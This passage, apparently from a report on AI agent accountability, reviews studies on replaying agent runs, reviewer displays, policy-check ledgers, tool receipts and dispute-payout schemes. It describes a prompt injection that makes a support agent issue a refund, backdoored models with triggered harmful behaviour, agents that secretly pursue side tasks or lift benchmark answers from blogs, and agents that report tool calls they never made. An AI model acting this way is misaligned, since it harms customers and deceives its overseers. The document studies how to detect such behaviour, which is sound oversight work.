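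In tests by Alves and colleagues, faulty memory also made outputs vary until they required error-correcting memory. In a live dispute, a fault like that could make an honest host lose its stake. They report no actual disputes and give no figure for the cost of a full challenge.

The platform would not settle the original complaint. The committee recomputes the model's output, including the refund request, but it does not recompute what the payment company did with that request. The platform does not yet cover calls to outside tools, though Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of them. The challenge would also have to come in time, and this customer waited a month.

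### When only a rough match is possible

Most operators use hosted models that they cannot control that closely. Zhou proposes that each agent's certificate state one of three levels of reproducibility. At the "full" level, a rerun must give exactly the same output, and any difference counts as a violation. At the "statistical" level, the similarity between the rerun's output and the original must reach a set threshold. At the "none" level, a rerun proves nothing either way, and the agent loses access to some sensitive credentials.

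Choosing the threshold is difficult. Zhou suggests 0.98 for computer code and 0.10 for prose, on the same 0-to-1 scale, and says that outputs from different models fall well below 0.10. But in the paper's own data, outputs from different models averaged 0.114, so a host that swapped models might often pass at a threshold of 0.10. Zhou calculates elsewhere that 0.146 best separates same-model pairs from different-model pairs, but Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.169 against itself, with wide variation, so honest operators using it would probably fail many checks. Zhou responds by combining four measures of similarity, including word overlap.

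Repeated checks give firmer evidence than a single one. Suppose a substituted model would fail the check on a share ε of all prompts. The chance that it passes n random checks in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small probability α gives the largest failure rate that the results leave plausible:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 1%, 50 passes in a row put an upper bound of about 9% on the host's failure rate, and 200 passes lower the bound to 2.3%. The bound holds only if the auditor picks the prompts at random and the host can't tell a check from ordinary business. It applies to the host's runs in general, so a customer's one disputed refund could still be among the failures.

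Zhou also tested the method on three open models that had been further trained to behave harmfully only when triggered. This training had also changed the models' ordinary answers, so replaying ten prompts exposed the altered model about 99% of the time.

### Changing one step

Sometimes nobody disputes what happened, and the operator wants to know which step to fix. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer's message that contains an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, makes the payment and then sends the customer a polite message about it. The mistake was the decision to refund, one step before the payment.

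Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model take that step again, and lets the run continue from there. It does this many times and compares how often the bad outcome returns. Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can look important. Shah therefore selects the last step at which a redo still makes a statistically clear difference. Suppose the bad outcome is a refund. If redoing either the order lookup or the decision to refund prevented it in 60% of reruns, and redoing the refund call never did, the decision would be the step to fix.

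That rule can't divide responsibility between two steps that cause a failure only together. For those cases the program uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the others. Shah tested it on an artificial run that failed only if two particular steps went wrong. Redoing both steps cut the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, so each should get half of the 0.91 reduction, or 0.455. The program assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero to a third step that had no influence.

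A replay may not reproduce the original run, so the program reports an action-match rate, which measures how closely the replay repeats the recorded actions. A low rate shows the user that the reconstruction is poor. A model running on a local machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, replayed exactly. Shah gives no rates for hosted models.

The evidence so far comes from artificial runs with known causes, and the demonstrations use imitation tools. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope, so the shop would need a dummy payment service before it could try this on refunds. The obvious alternative is to ask a language model to read the log and name the step that caused the failure, but Shah cites an accuracy of only about 14% for this approach on Who&When, a benchmark of agent failures. Shah did not run the program on that benchmark, so how the two compare there is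 unknown.

The computation required is another obstacle. Testing three changes to each of 200 events in a run, with ten reruns per change, would take 6,000 reruns. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict which events are worth replaying. Their program turns the log into a graph of messages, tool calls and memory entries, and calculates 13 features for each event, such as how central it is in the graph. A model then ranks the events. It was trained on earlier replays in which a program removed one event at a time and measured the effect.

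Cha and colleagues tested it on 163,815 events from 37 families of traces. On families it had not seen in training, its top five picks included 93% of the most influential events, compared with 73% for an earlier, simpler formula and 45% for random picks. Actual replay found 91%, using an average of 11.8 replays per trace, but that figure comes from a separate evaluation in which even the theoretical best was 89%. The results therefore suggest that prediction can narrow down where to look with little computation, but not that it is more accurate than replay. A prediction that a step mattered would be poor evidence in a dispute, because nobody has tried changing the step.

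### What a match proves

If a rerun under the stated conditions reproduces the recorded output exactly, the stated model does produce that output from that input, so it is unlikely that somebody invented or edited the output. A longer output is better evidence of which model produced it. Several models might produce the same short request to refund $180 on order A-20391, but two models are unlikely to write the same 300-word message by chance. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because rounding differences or an update can explain it as easily as tampering can, unless the hardware, software and model versions were all fixed.

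A rerun also doesn't check whether its input is authentic. If the harness had altered the customer's words, the rerun would reproduce the model's response to the altered version. Zhou's design deals with this by having the sender sign the input, but customers in a chat window don't do that. The same problem arises when one agent passes work to another. Zhou proves that if one agent in a chain can't be replayed, a perfect match for the next agent shows only that it correctly processed whatever it received.

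Checking that a record is intact does not establish whether the agent was right. Hu and colleagues test a receipt's integrity separately from whether the cited passage supports the claim. Their checker rejected all 144 receipts with alterations such as changed hashes, quotations or event orders, but accepted all 16 in which the claim merely shared enough words with the passage. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged, this word-matching test accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, and a stricter test that looked for conflicting numbers, names and dates accepted 7%.

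A matching replay also doesn't show that the action was allowed. To establish that, someone has to apply the policy to the recorded facts. Even then, Rhodes and Kang note that a harmful action covered by permission is valid under their test, though that doesn't make it wise. If the agent wrongly took "whatever is quickest" as consent, an exact rerun would repeat the mistake.

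## How much checking effort does a better record save?

Even with a good record, somebody still has to read it and apply the policy. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers and research engineers who regularly use agents how long it takes them to understand a run. Most of the estimates were one to two hours or longer, for runs that lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. One researcher's runs took 5 to 30 minutes and needed 30 minutes to an hour of study afterwards, so checking a run could take longer than the run itself. A refund chat is easier to review than exploratory research, but the shop has far more chats than a researcher has runs.

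A better record might shorten the review, help the reviewer catch more errors, or only make the reviewer more confident. Confidence alone doesn't help, because a confident reviewer who has missed an error is more likely to let it stand.

### Reading a list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its actions as text, with summaries and screenshots.

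In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and could correct it as it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right figure. Participants did better at adding a pizza to an online cart, with one failure in nine attempts. In that attempt, the participant believed the log, which showed that the agent had added three items. The cart contained two, so reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error.

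The second study tested three handmade summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with clickable citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took longest, averaging 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 for each of the others. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

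For the third study, the researchers added a checklist, highlights and links to the ordinary Magentic-UI display and compared the two versions. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. The average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds with the new display, and the share of correct judgements rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. Accuracy rose because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

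The new display cut the average time for reviews in which participants caught an error from 271 seconds to 230, but the study had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval includes no saving. The display also raised participants' average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval for that effect only just excludes zero.

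Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence. The ticks came from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if it was wrongly recorded as met in the trace.

### Showing the evidence itself

Most steps in a trace aren't needed to check the final answer. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers went through 96 recorded runs of web agents and marked every step that someone would need to trace or verify the answer. They marked 297 of the 1,177 steps (25%). The others included loading home pages, scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

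HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the web pages and passages that support an answer. It then opens those pages in a live browser window, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the passages. In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches Highland Park, Michigan. The reviewer can see the wrong place name and correct it on the page without setting the other filters again.

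HANSEL found 86% of the pages that the researchers had labeled as containing evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected had that label. A reviewer who relied only on its selection would miss about one relevant page in seven.

In the user study, 14 people recruited at a university each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat interface with source links, and could see the full list of steps in both. They had to submit the right answer, correcting the original if it was wrong. On the tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it.

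Accuracy changed less. Participants submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Average confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

Screen recordings help explain the time saved. With the ordinary interface, participants often repeated the agent's searches in their own browsers, and they completed only 2 of their 42 correct checks without leaving the interface, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. The times cover only the participants' work, so they exclude the time the language model took to prepare the pages.

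### Finding facts in a long run

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, a display for people who run several agents at once. It separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls and shows how long each activity took and which files the agent produced. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two long research runs, one shown in AgentGUI and the other in the standard dashboard for the same agent software.

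The eight participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. AgentGUI saved them an average of 59 seconds on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about its output files. They also answered the other three types of question faster on average, but eight people are too few to rule out chance. Accuracy rose from 80% with the dashboard to 93% with AgentGUI, partly because one participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

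These questions mainly tested whether people could find information in a run, and the quiz specified where to look. A clerk who wants to know when the agent issued a refund has a similar task. Deciding whether the agent should have issued it is harder, and AgentGUI's results provide little evidence about that.

| Study | People | Average time, ordinary display → new display | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 7) |
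|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | 233 → 221 seconds | 73% → 77% | 4.2 → 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues (HANSEL) | 14 | 168 → 130 seconds, correct answers only | 75% → 82% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues (AgentGUI) | 8 | 145 → 90 seconds | 80% → 93% | No figure |

The three studies found time savings of 5%, 22% and 38%. These are all smaller than the two-thirds reduction in the cost model's invented refund example, where a better record cuts a check from twelve minutes to four. But participants in all three studies had a detailed trace with either display, so the results measure the value of presenting a good record better. Replacing a debugging log that lacks the amount and the conversation could save more, but none of the studies tested that. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them, and they may check less carefully in everyday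 work.

### Writing one ledger for many policies

Language models can do some of the checking, but they too have to read the trace, and the operator pays for every token. The cost multiplies when the rules change. If the shop decides in December that refunds above $150 need a manager's approval, it may want to know how many of November's refunds would have broken the new rule. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, propose condensing each run once and reusing the result:

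1. A "writer" model reads the whole trace without seeing any policy.
2. It writes a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did and what resulted, with no judgement about whether the agent behaved well.
3. When somebody wants to check a policy, a "reader" model receives the policy and the ledger, but not the trace.
4. The reader gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

The study tested two kinds of ledger. The structured kind has seven fixed sections, including the user's request, the actions that changed something, and any limits the user set. The narrative kind is a chronological prose account of about 1,100 tokens. Checks of policies that combine several facts were more accurate with the narrative ledger, apparently because it kept more details. One structured ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount needed to check a spending limit. Across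 611 actions, the narrative ledgers kept the recipient, amount or file name with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the structured ones.

The main tests used 900 runs, 300 from each of three benchmarks. SHADE-Arena includes agents that secretly carry out a harmful side task, tau-bench covers airline and retail customer service, and tau²-bench covers telephone support in which the customer can also use tools. A script determined the correct verdicts from the tool results.

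Accuracy in the table is the chance that a run that broke a policy gets a higher suspicion score than one that complied. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1. The "plain wording" column covers the same kind of single-action rules, written without tool names. The last column covers 159 runs by agents that operate a computer.

| What the reader model receives | One action, SHADE-Arena | Several facts, SHADE-Arena | One action, tau-bench | Plain wording, tau-bench | Computer use |
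|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative ledger | 0.889 | 0.777 | 0.938 | 0.920 | 0.770 |
| Full action log | 0.862 | 0.678 | 0.910 | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Ledger plus full action log | 0.886 | 0.691 | 0.911 | 0.789 | 0.878 |
| Whole trace | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.896 |
| Whole trace, larger model | 0.923 | 0.713 | 0.929 | 0.829 | 0.919 |

The first four rows use the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The last row comes from separate runs with the 31-billion-parameter version. The tau-bench columns are not a perfectly fair comparison because, for half of those runs, the full action log included the tool calls but the text given to the ledger writer and the whole-trace readers did not.

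The small model was clearly more accurate with the narrative ledger than with the whole trace on four of the eight sets of policies in the main tests, and there was no clear difference on the other four. Adding the full action log to the ledger made the model less accurate on policies that involved several facts and on plainly worded ones. Like the human reviewers, the model seems to have struggled with too much material. It could do about as well from the whole trace if it first listed the relevant actions, but it then needed about 30,000 tokens per SHADE-Arena check, compared with 2,100 with the ledger.

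Nagarajan and colleagues also set score thresholds meant to flag at most one compliant run in ten. At those thresholds, on SHADE-Arena policies involving several facts, the small model caught 60% of violations from the ledger and 6% from the whole trace. The larger model caught 45% from the whole trace.

### When the ledger pays for itself

Writing a ledger costs more than a single check of the trace, so the method pays only if the operator reuses the ledger. If writing it takes w tokens, a check of the whole trace takes t and a check of the ledger takes l, the ledger is cheaper once the number of checks, k, satisfies

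k > w / (t − l)

For SHADE-Arena this gives 31,900 / (30,100 − 2,100), or 1.14, so the ledger pays from the second policy onward. With eight policies, the total is about 49,000 tokens per run instead of 240,000. The saving is smaller on shorter runs:

| Benchmark | Tokens to write the ledger | Tokens per check, ledger | Tokens per check, whole trace | Policies needed | Policies needed if generated tokens cost four times as much |
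|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 31,900 | 2,100 | 30,100 | 2 | 2 |
| tau-bench | 5,200 | 1,200 | 4,200 | 2 | 3 |
| tau²-bench | 5,300 | 1,700 | 3,900 | 3 | 5 |

The last column matters because model providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and writing a ledger generates much more text than giving a verdict.

The saving depends on policies arriving one at a time. In a test with ten policies for a calendar agent, checking each policy separately took 62,000 tokens per run with a ledger and 504,000 without one. Checking all ten in one call took 48,000 tokens with a ledger and 51,000 without one, with similar accuracy. An operator that knows all its policies in advance can check them together, so it gains little from a ledger.

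The calculation also assumes that the operator checks every run it writes a ledger for. Suppose the shop wrote ledgers for 100 chats as long as those in tau-bench, then checked five of them against two policies each. It would use about 528,000 tokens, compared with 42,000 for rereading the five traces. The shop would do better to write a chat's ledger only when it first needs to check that chat.

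### What a ledger loses

In the computer-use runs, much of the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs, which the ledgers left out. Ledgers also did badly on two policies that depended on the content of a message, such as a ban on sending someone's private information to others. On these policies, the small model averaged 0.559 with the narrative ledger, which is close to guessing, and 0.685 with the whole trace. The refund complaint also depends on the content of a message, and a ledger might accurately record the agent's $180 refund but leave out the words "whatever is quickest".

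Some ledgers did not record who had acted. In tau²-bench, customers could turn on international roaming themselves, but one policy forbade the agent to do it for them. In 14 compliant runs, the narrative ledger mentioned that roaming was turned on but not that the customer had done it, and the reader wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of them.

Any fact left out of a ledger is also missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original traces and having a person read them before any serious decision. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

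For simple rules, a record made by a script may be enough. Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a script that lists each tool call with its amounts, addresses and account numbers, much like detailed execution receipts. On single-action policies in tau²-bench, a reader with this list scored 0.994, slightly above the 0.979 scored with the narrative ledger, and used fewer tokens. On tau-bench policies that depend on several facts, the reader with the list scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The list left out the user's messages, as any log of only tool calls does.

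### Checking what the agent says against its receipts

The shop may also want to check what the agent tells a customer before she reads it. An agent can say "I have refunded $180" without having made the tool call, or say that no replacement is in stock when the stock lookup found twelve. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a design called NabaOS that compares such statements with the harness's signed receipts.

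The model has to label each factual statement in its answer by source, such as a tool result, an inference, an outside source or a finding that nothing exists, and give the number of the supporting receipt. The checker tests each kind differently. For a tool result, it looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the stated numbers and facts with the recorded ones. For an inference, it checks that the facts behind it appear in a receipt. If the agent says a search found nothing, the receipt must show zero results. The system labels anything without support as "ungrounded" and shows the user how well the receipts support the answer.

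The test set has 1,800 made-up agent responses in four languages, 1,200 with a planted error and 600 without. The overall results were as follows:

| Method | Planted errors detected | Clean responses flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | 91% | 4% | 12 milliseconds |
| Classifier trained on features of the response | 68% | 10% | 50 milliseconds |
| Comparing the answer's meaning with the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1 to 2 seconds |
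| Asking the model twice and comparing | 45% | 12% | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Fixed text patterns | 35% | 8% | 2 milliseconds |

The detection rates for each type of error don't quite match the overall 91%. NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false reports that nothing was found, 89.1% of wrong facts, 87.6% of wrong counts, 82.3% of inferences presented as facts and 78.4% of invented sources. The set contains 200 errors of each type, so the overall rate should be the average of these rates, about 87%, which is still well above the rates for the other methods.

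The published receipt format also has a gap. Its signature covers the tool's name, the time and the hashes of the input and output, but not the two fields the checker relies on, the result count and the extracted facts. The paper states that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but under the printed formula it would not. A checker with the original output could recalculate the count, and a designer could fix the gap by adding both fields to the signed text.

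The paper contrasts receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm that a particular model produced an output without running the model again. It reports that such proofs take minutes per query and usually need specialised graphics hardware. A proof could show that the shop's model produced the sentence "I have refunded $180", but not that the sentence is true. A receipt can show whether the harness recorded such a refund, though it doesn't identify the model that wrote the sentence. The comparison uses published descriptions of proof systems, and the experiments did not run any of them on the test set.

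In this test, the system's confidence ratings matched its accuracy fairly well. Statements it rated "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and those it rated "unreliable" were correct 23.4% of the time. Such ratings are more useful than a display that makes people surer of wrong answers, but the experiments did not test how people respond to them. A planted error such as "5 emails" instead of "3 emails" is also easier to define than a misleading paraphrase, and the paper acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. The method also depends on the model adding the required labels. Depending on the model, 8% to 15% of responses lacked them, and the system treated those responses as ungrounded.

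### What logs add to a pass-or-fail score

People who test agents on benchmarks usually check only the result, which takes little effort. Reading the logs as well adds work, so here a better record improves the verdict without saving effort. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI systems.

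Logs can show that a pass was undeserved. Some agents found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, and others copied a software fix from a later version of the same code. Failures can also be misleading. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and a fault in one scoring program understated a model's performance by 16%.

The largest effect that Kirgis and colleagues report from their own analysis is that faulty and ambiguous airline tasks in tau-bench led the benchmark to understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. Performance here means how often an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists 24 of its 50 tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. An operator that chose an agent by its score alone could have rejected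 a good one because of errors in the test.

A pass-or-fail score also treats all failures alike. One coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error and another because it deleted a whole branch of the code. In customer service, Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A $360 refund for the $180 grinder gets the same score as a failure to issue any refund, although only the overpayment costs the shop money.

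How much reading this takes depends on the purpose. The first step in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is to define that purpose. In its example, the analysts ran an agent on 40 hacking challenges and used the logs to check whether the test had worked as intended. For a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, even if it raises some false alarms, because a person can quickly check the few runs it flags. Estimating how often agents make a common mistake requires more care, since false alarms would distort the count.

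Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations. Their main reason for reading logs is the errors it exposes. The hours it takes would depend on the same tools for people and models, and how much work those tools save is still uncertain.

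## Does a better record make disputes cheaper and more accurate?

A better record can make the verdict in a dispute more likely to be right, or make it cheaper to reach. Some evidence supports the first effect, but very little supports the second. No published study seems to have compared what it costs people to settle real disputes over agents' actions with poor records and with good ones.

The closest evidence is a test of a scheme in which a program settles claims. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that operators promise users a fixed payment if an agent breaks certain rules, and put down a deposit to back the promise. Despite the name, no insurance company takes part. The scheme is meant to replace arrangements in which users depend on the operator for both evidence and compensation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025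 business terms, for example, generally cap liability at twelve months of fees.

### A claim from deposit to payout

If the shop adopted this scheme for its refund agent, a claim would go as follows:

1. The shop promises that the agent will issue no refund unless the customer has approved that exact refund. The promise consists of a test that a program can run on the trace, the settings for that test, a payout (say $180) and a reserve to fund payouts. The shop deposits the reserve in an escrow contract, a program on a public blockchain that releases money only under fixed rules. The contract stores hashes of the test and its settings, so the shop can't change them unnoticed.
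2. When the customer opens a chat, the shop registers the session, an address for paying her and a public key for checking that session's signatures.
3. Recording software in the harness logs each tool call, its result and any permission decision. After every entry it signs a checkpoint and sends it to the customer's device. It also signs a checkpoint announcing each tool call in advance, and the call runs only after her device has verified and stored that checkpoint.
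4. The software posts hashes of the log to the blockchain as well, by default after ten new entries or 30 seconds, and a final one when the session ends. These protect customers who keep no checkpoints.
5. The customer files a challenge that names the session and the broken promise. She attaches her newest checkpoint, if she has one, and puts down a bond. The contract sets aside $180 from the reserve.
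6. The shop has three days to send the trace and the settings to an independent verifier, which compares them with the posted hashes and the customer's checkpoint and then runs the test.
7. If the test finds a violation, the contract pays the customer $180 and returns her bond. Otherwise the $180 goes back to the reserve and the shop receives the bond.

The customer in the example might be too late to file a challenge, because the scheme stops accepting them thirty days after the final hash and she complained after a month. The payout also doesn't depend on her loss, so she would get $180 even though a replacement grinder now costs $240.

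### Losing by default

If the shop sends nothing within three days, or its trace doesn't match the hashes or the customer's checkpoint, the verifier rules against it. This puts the risk of a missing record on the shop, which controls the record. The shop therefore has a reason to keep it, and the two sides don't have to argue about what the lost entries contained. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* takes a stricter approach, under which a missing record can make a claim undecidable.

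The drawback is that some honest operators will lose disputes. The recording software holds new entries in memory until it has sent them to storage, so a crash can erase them. If the customer's checkpoint covers a lost entry, the operator has to pay. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a payout therefore doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule.

A test of the procedure ran 16 challenges on Base, a public blockchain, over sessions in which an agent wrote files. Six challenges concerned permitted, approved writes and ended in "no violation". Eight concerned forbidden or unapproved writes, or altered records, and all succeeded. In the last two, the operator deleted a forbidden write from its records before posting any hashes. The posted hashes covered only the edited trace, so they couldn't expose the deletion, and the user won only with a signed checkpoint. These were scripted tests, so they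 show that the procedure works as designed but not how real parties would behave.

The scheme also assumes that the operator installs the recording software, unmodified, at every point where the agent calls a tool or receives permission. This is a large assumption, because harnesses in the *Hearsay* experiments left out messages and wrote false ones during the run. A customer can catch the shop editing the log afterwards, but the scheme doesn't protect against a harness that bypasses the recorder or passes work to another agent without one.

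### Accuracy with ordinary and structured records

Hua and colleagues measured how often their tests would detect a violation in recorded runs of three benchmarks: AgentDojo, whose tasks contain hostile instructions; tau³-bench, a newer version of the airline and retail benchmark; and ClawsBench, which simulates office work. They then changed the tau³-bench and ClawsBench harnesses to record more facts as separate data fields. In tau³-bench, for example, they gave the agent a tool for requesting approval, so the customer's answer became a field in the record instead of only a sentence in the chat.

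| Benchmark and model | Violating runs | Detected, ordinary records | Detected, structured records | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 251 (94.4%) | Not tested | 7 of 97 | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 148 (91.9%) | Not tested | 9 of 97 | Not tested |
| tau³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 20 (16.3%) | 77 (62.6%) | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
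| tau³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 29 (19.2%) | 87 (57.6%) | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The overall rise in detection from 63.6% to 79.8% understates how much structured records helped on customer service, the setting closest to the refund. Detection there rose from 49 of 274 violating runs (18%) to 164 (60%), though the tests still missed two violations in five. The overall rise is smaller because AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violating runs and its figures are the same in both totals. Its planted attacks mostly try to send money or data to outsiders, which a list of permitted recipients catches easily.

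Better logging may not explain the whole gain, because the new approval tool changed how the agents worked. The researchers also changed three sentences of the benchmark's policy and labelled violations against the new version. Promises that used the new approval record detected violations in 136 of the tau³-bench runs.

The labels have weaknesses too. For AgentDojo, a violation means that the benchmark's own check found the attack had succeeded. For the other two benchmarks, each run's label is the majority vote of three language models. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each of these two benchmarks and resolved their disagreements. The models agreed with them on 27 of the tau³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. In the ClawsBench sample, the models found only one of the five violations the people found. The full set of 60 ClawsBench runs may therefore contain many more than the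 eight labelled violations, so detecting three of those eight is very weak evidence of the true detection rate.

A run counts as detected if the tests find any violation in it, even one that the labellers didn't mark. This matters less than it might, because in 44 of the 49 detected tau³-bench runs, the tests found a violation of a policy that at least two of the models also marked as broken.

Fifteen of the 22 false alarms with structured records arose because the relevant permission was in ordinary language. In one run, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the message. The address wasn't in the structured list of permitted recipients, so the test reported a violation. The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous rules. For example, one rule required the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company, and an agent broke it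 when the user had named the exact file to share. In a live scheme, the operator would have to pay a user who filed a claim over either run, even though the agent had followed that user's instructions.

### What the procedure costs

The automated part of the procedure is very cheap.

| Step | Cost measured by Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Recording a tool call | Under 20 milliseconds, or under 80 with signed checkpoints |
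| Posting hashes for a session with 20 file writes | About 0.4 to 0.5 cents at the default frequency, or 0.1 cents for a final hash alone |
| Filing a challenge | About 0.5 cents |
| Submitting the verdict | About 0.2 cents |
| Delivering and checking a trace of 10,000 entries | 0.4 seconds for delivery and signing, 0.3 seconds for checking |

With the OpenClaw harness, signed checkpoints added 49 milliseconds to each tool call, about 1.3% of the 3.8 seconds an agent typically took per call. The session fees exclude the cost of registering the promise and opening the session.

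These figures don't include anyone's working time. The customer has to notice the violation and file a claim, and the shop's staff may want to investigate before they pay. Somebody also has to turn the shop's policies into tests. Hua and colleagues wrote 30 promises for the airline and retail policies alone. An independent verifier would presumably charge for its work, and the reserve ties up money that the shop could use elsewhere. The researchers didn't measure any of this, so their results don't give a value for H, the cost of handling a dispute in the cost model.

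### Repairing the damage before paying

Money may be a poor remedy if an agent has deleted a company's customer database. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed technical and governance work on agents and found only two cases that clearly described recovery or rollback. Few cases connected a person's challenge to the record of the action, the evidence and a means of repair. According to the paper, this gap is worst for people who never chose to use the agent, since they may have no access to its interface or trace. Verifiable agent insurance doesn't help them either, because only a registered party to the session can claim.

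*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system called Recourse, in which an agent's operator commits in advance to repairing damage the agent causes. Before the agent acts, the operator deposits a bond and registers what the action may affect, how to undo it, which remaining losses the operator will cover, a formula for the payout, the evidence required and the deadlines. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, for instance, the operator first restores a saved copy. The payout, capped at $1,000, then depends on how many rows are still missing and how long the database was unavailable.

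How a claim is settled depends largely on who signed the receipts. If the service that hosts the database signed them, or anyone can check them by replaying the action from public data, the claim can settle automatically unless somebody challenges it. If only the operator's software signed them, the claim goes to arbitration, as do claims with incomplete evidence or a payout that requires judgement. The system excludes harms that nobody can measure or cap in advance, such as leaked data. An independent record therefore saves the parties the cost of an arbitrator here.

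So far that saving is theoretical. The researchers tested Recourse with a Postgres database, a code repository and imitation cloud software, all on a machine they controlled, so every receipt was the weaker kind that leads to arbitration. Their software cannot yet obtain a signature from an outside provider.

Automatic settlement also depends on someone checking claims during the challenge period. A challenger puts down a deposit and wins the claimant's deposit if the claim is false. If A is the claimant's deposit, γA the challenger's and c the cost of inspecting the evidence, a challenge is worthwhile only when the chance that the claim is false exceeds

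(γ + c/A) / (1 + γ)

With deposits of $10 each, a challenger who spends $6 on the inspection must be at least 80% sure the claim is false. If a better record cuts the inspection to $2, the threshold falls to 60%. With deposits of $1,000, the threshold is about 50% in both cases, so a cheaper check matters most for small claims. In a simulation where nobody challenged inflated claims, losses rose to about five times their usual level.

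Bindschaedler and colleagues report that Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half, compared with a system that only authorises actions and repairs what it can locally. This figure comes from simulated failures and doesn't measure the benefit of better evidence. In one published comparison, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. More than half of the reduction, 1,332 units, came from actions that the other system carried out and Recourse did not. The remaining 1,198 units were payouts, which shift a loss to the operator without reducing it. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did exactly as well. The argument for using a blockchain instead is that no single company could withhold the money or suppress a challenge.

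Estimates of the fees vary by a factor of thousands. Bindschaedler and colleagues put an undisputed claim on Base at $278 and a disputed one at $309, which is high for a scheme that pays at most $1,000. But they assumed a network price of 50 gwei (a gwei is a small unit of the currency used for fees). At the 0.011 gwei they measured on a test network, the same calculation gives about six cents. Hua and colleagues paid half a cent to file a challenge on the real network.

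### Pricing insurance from traces

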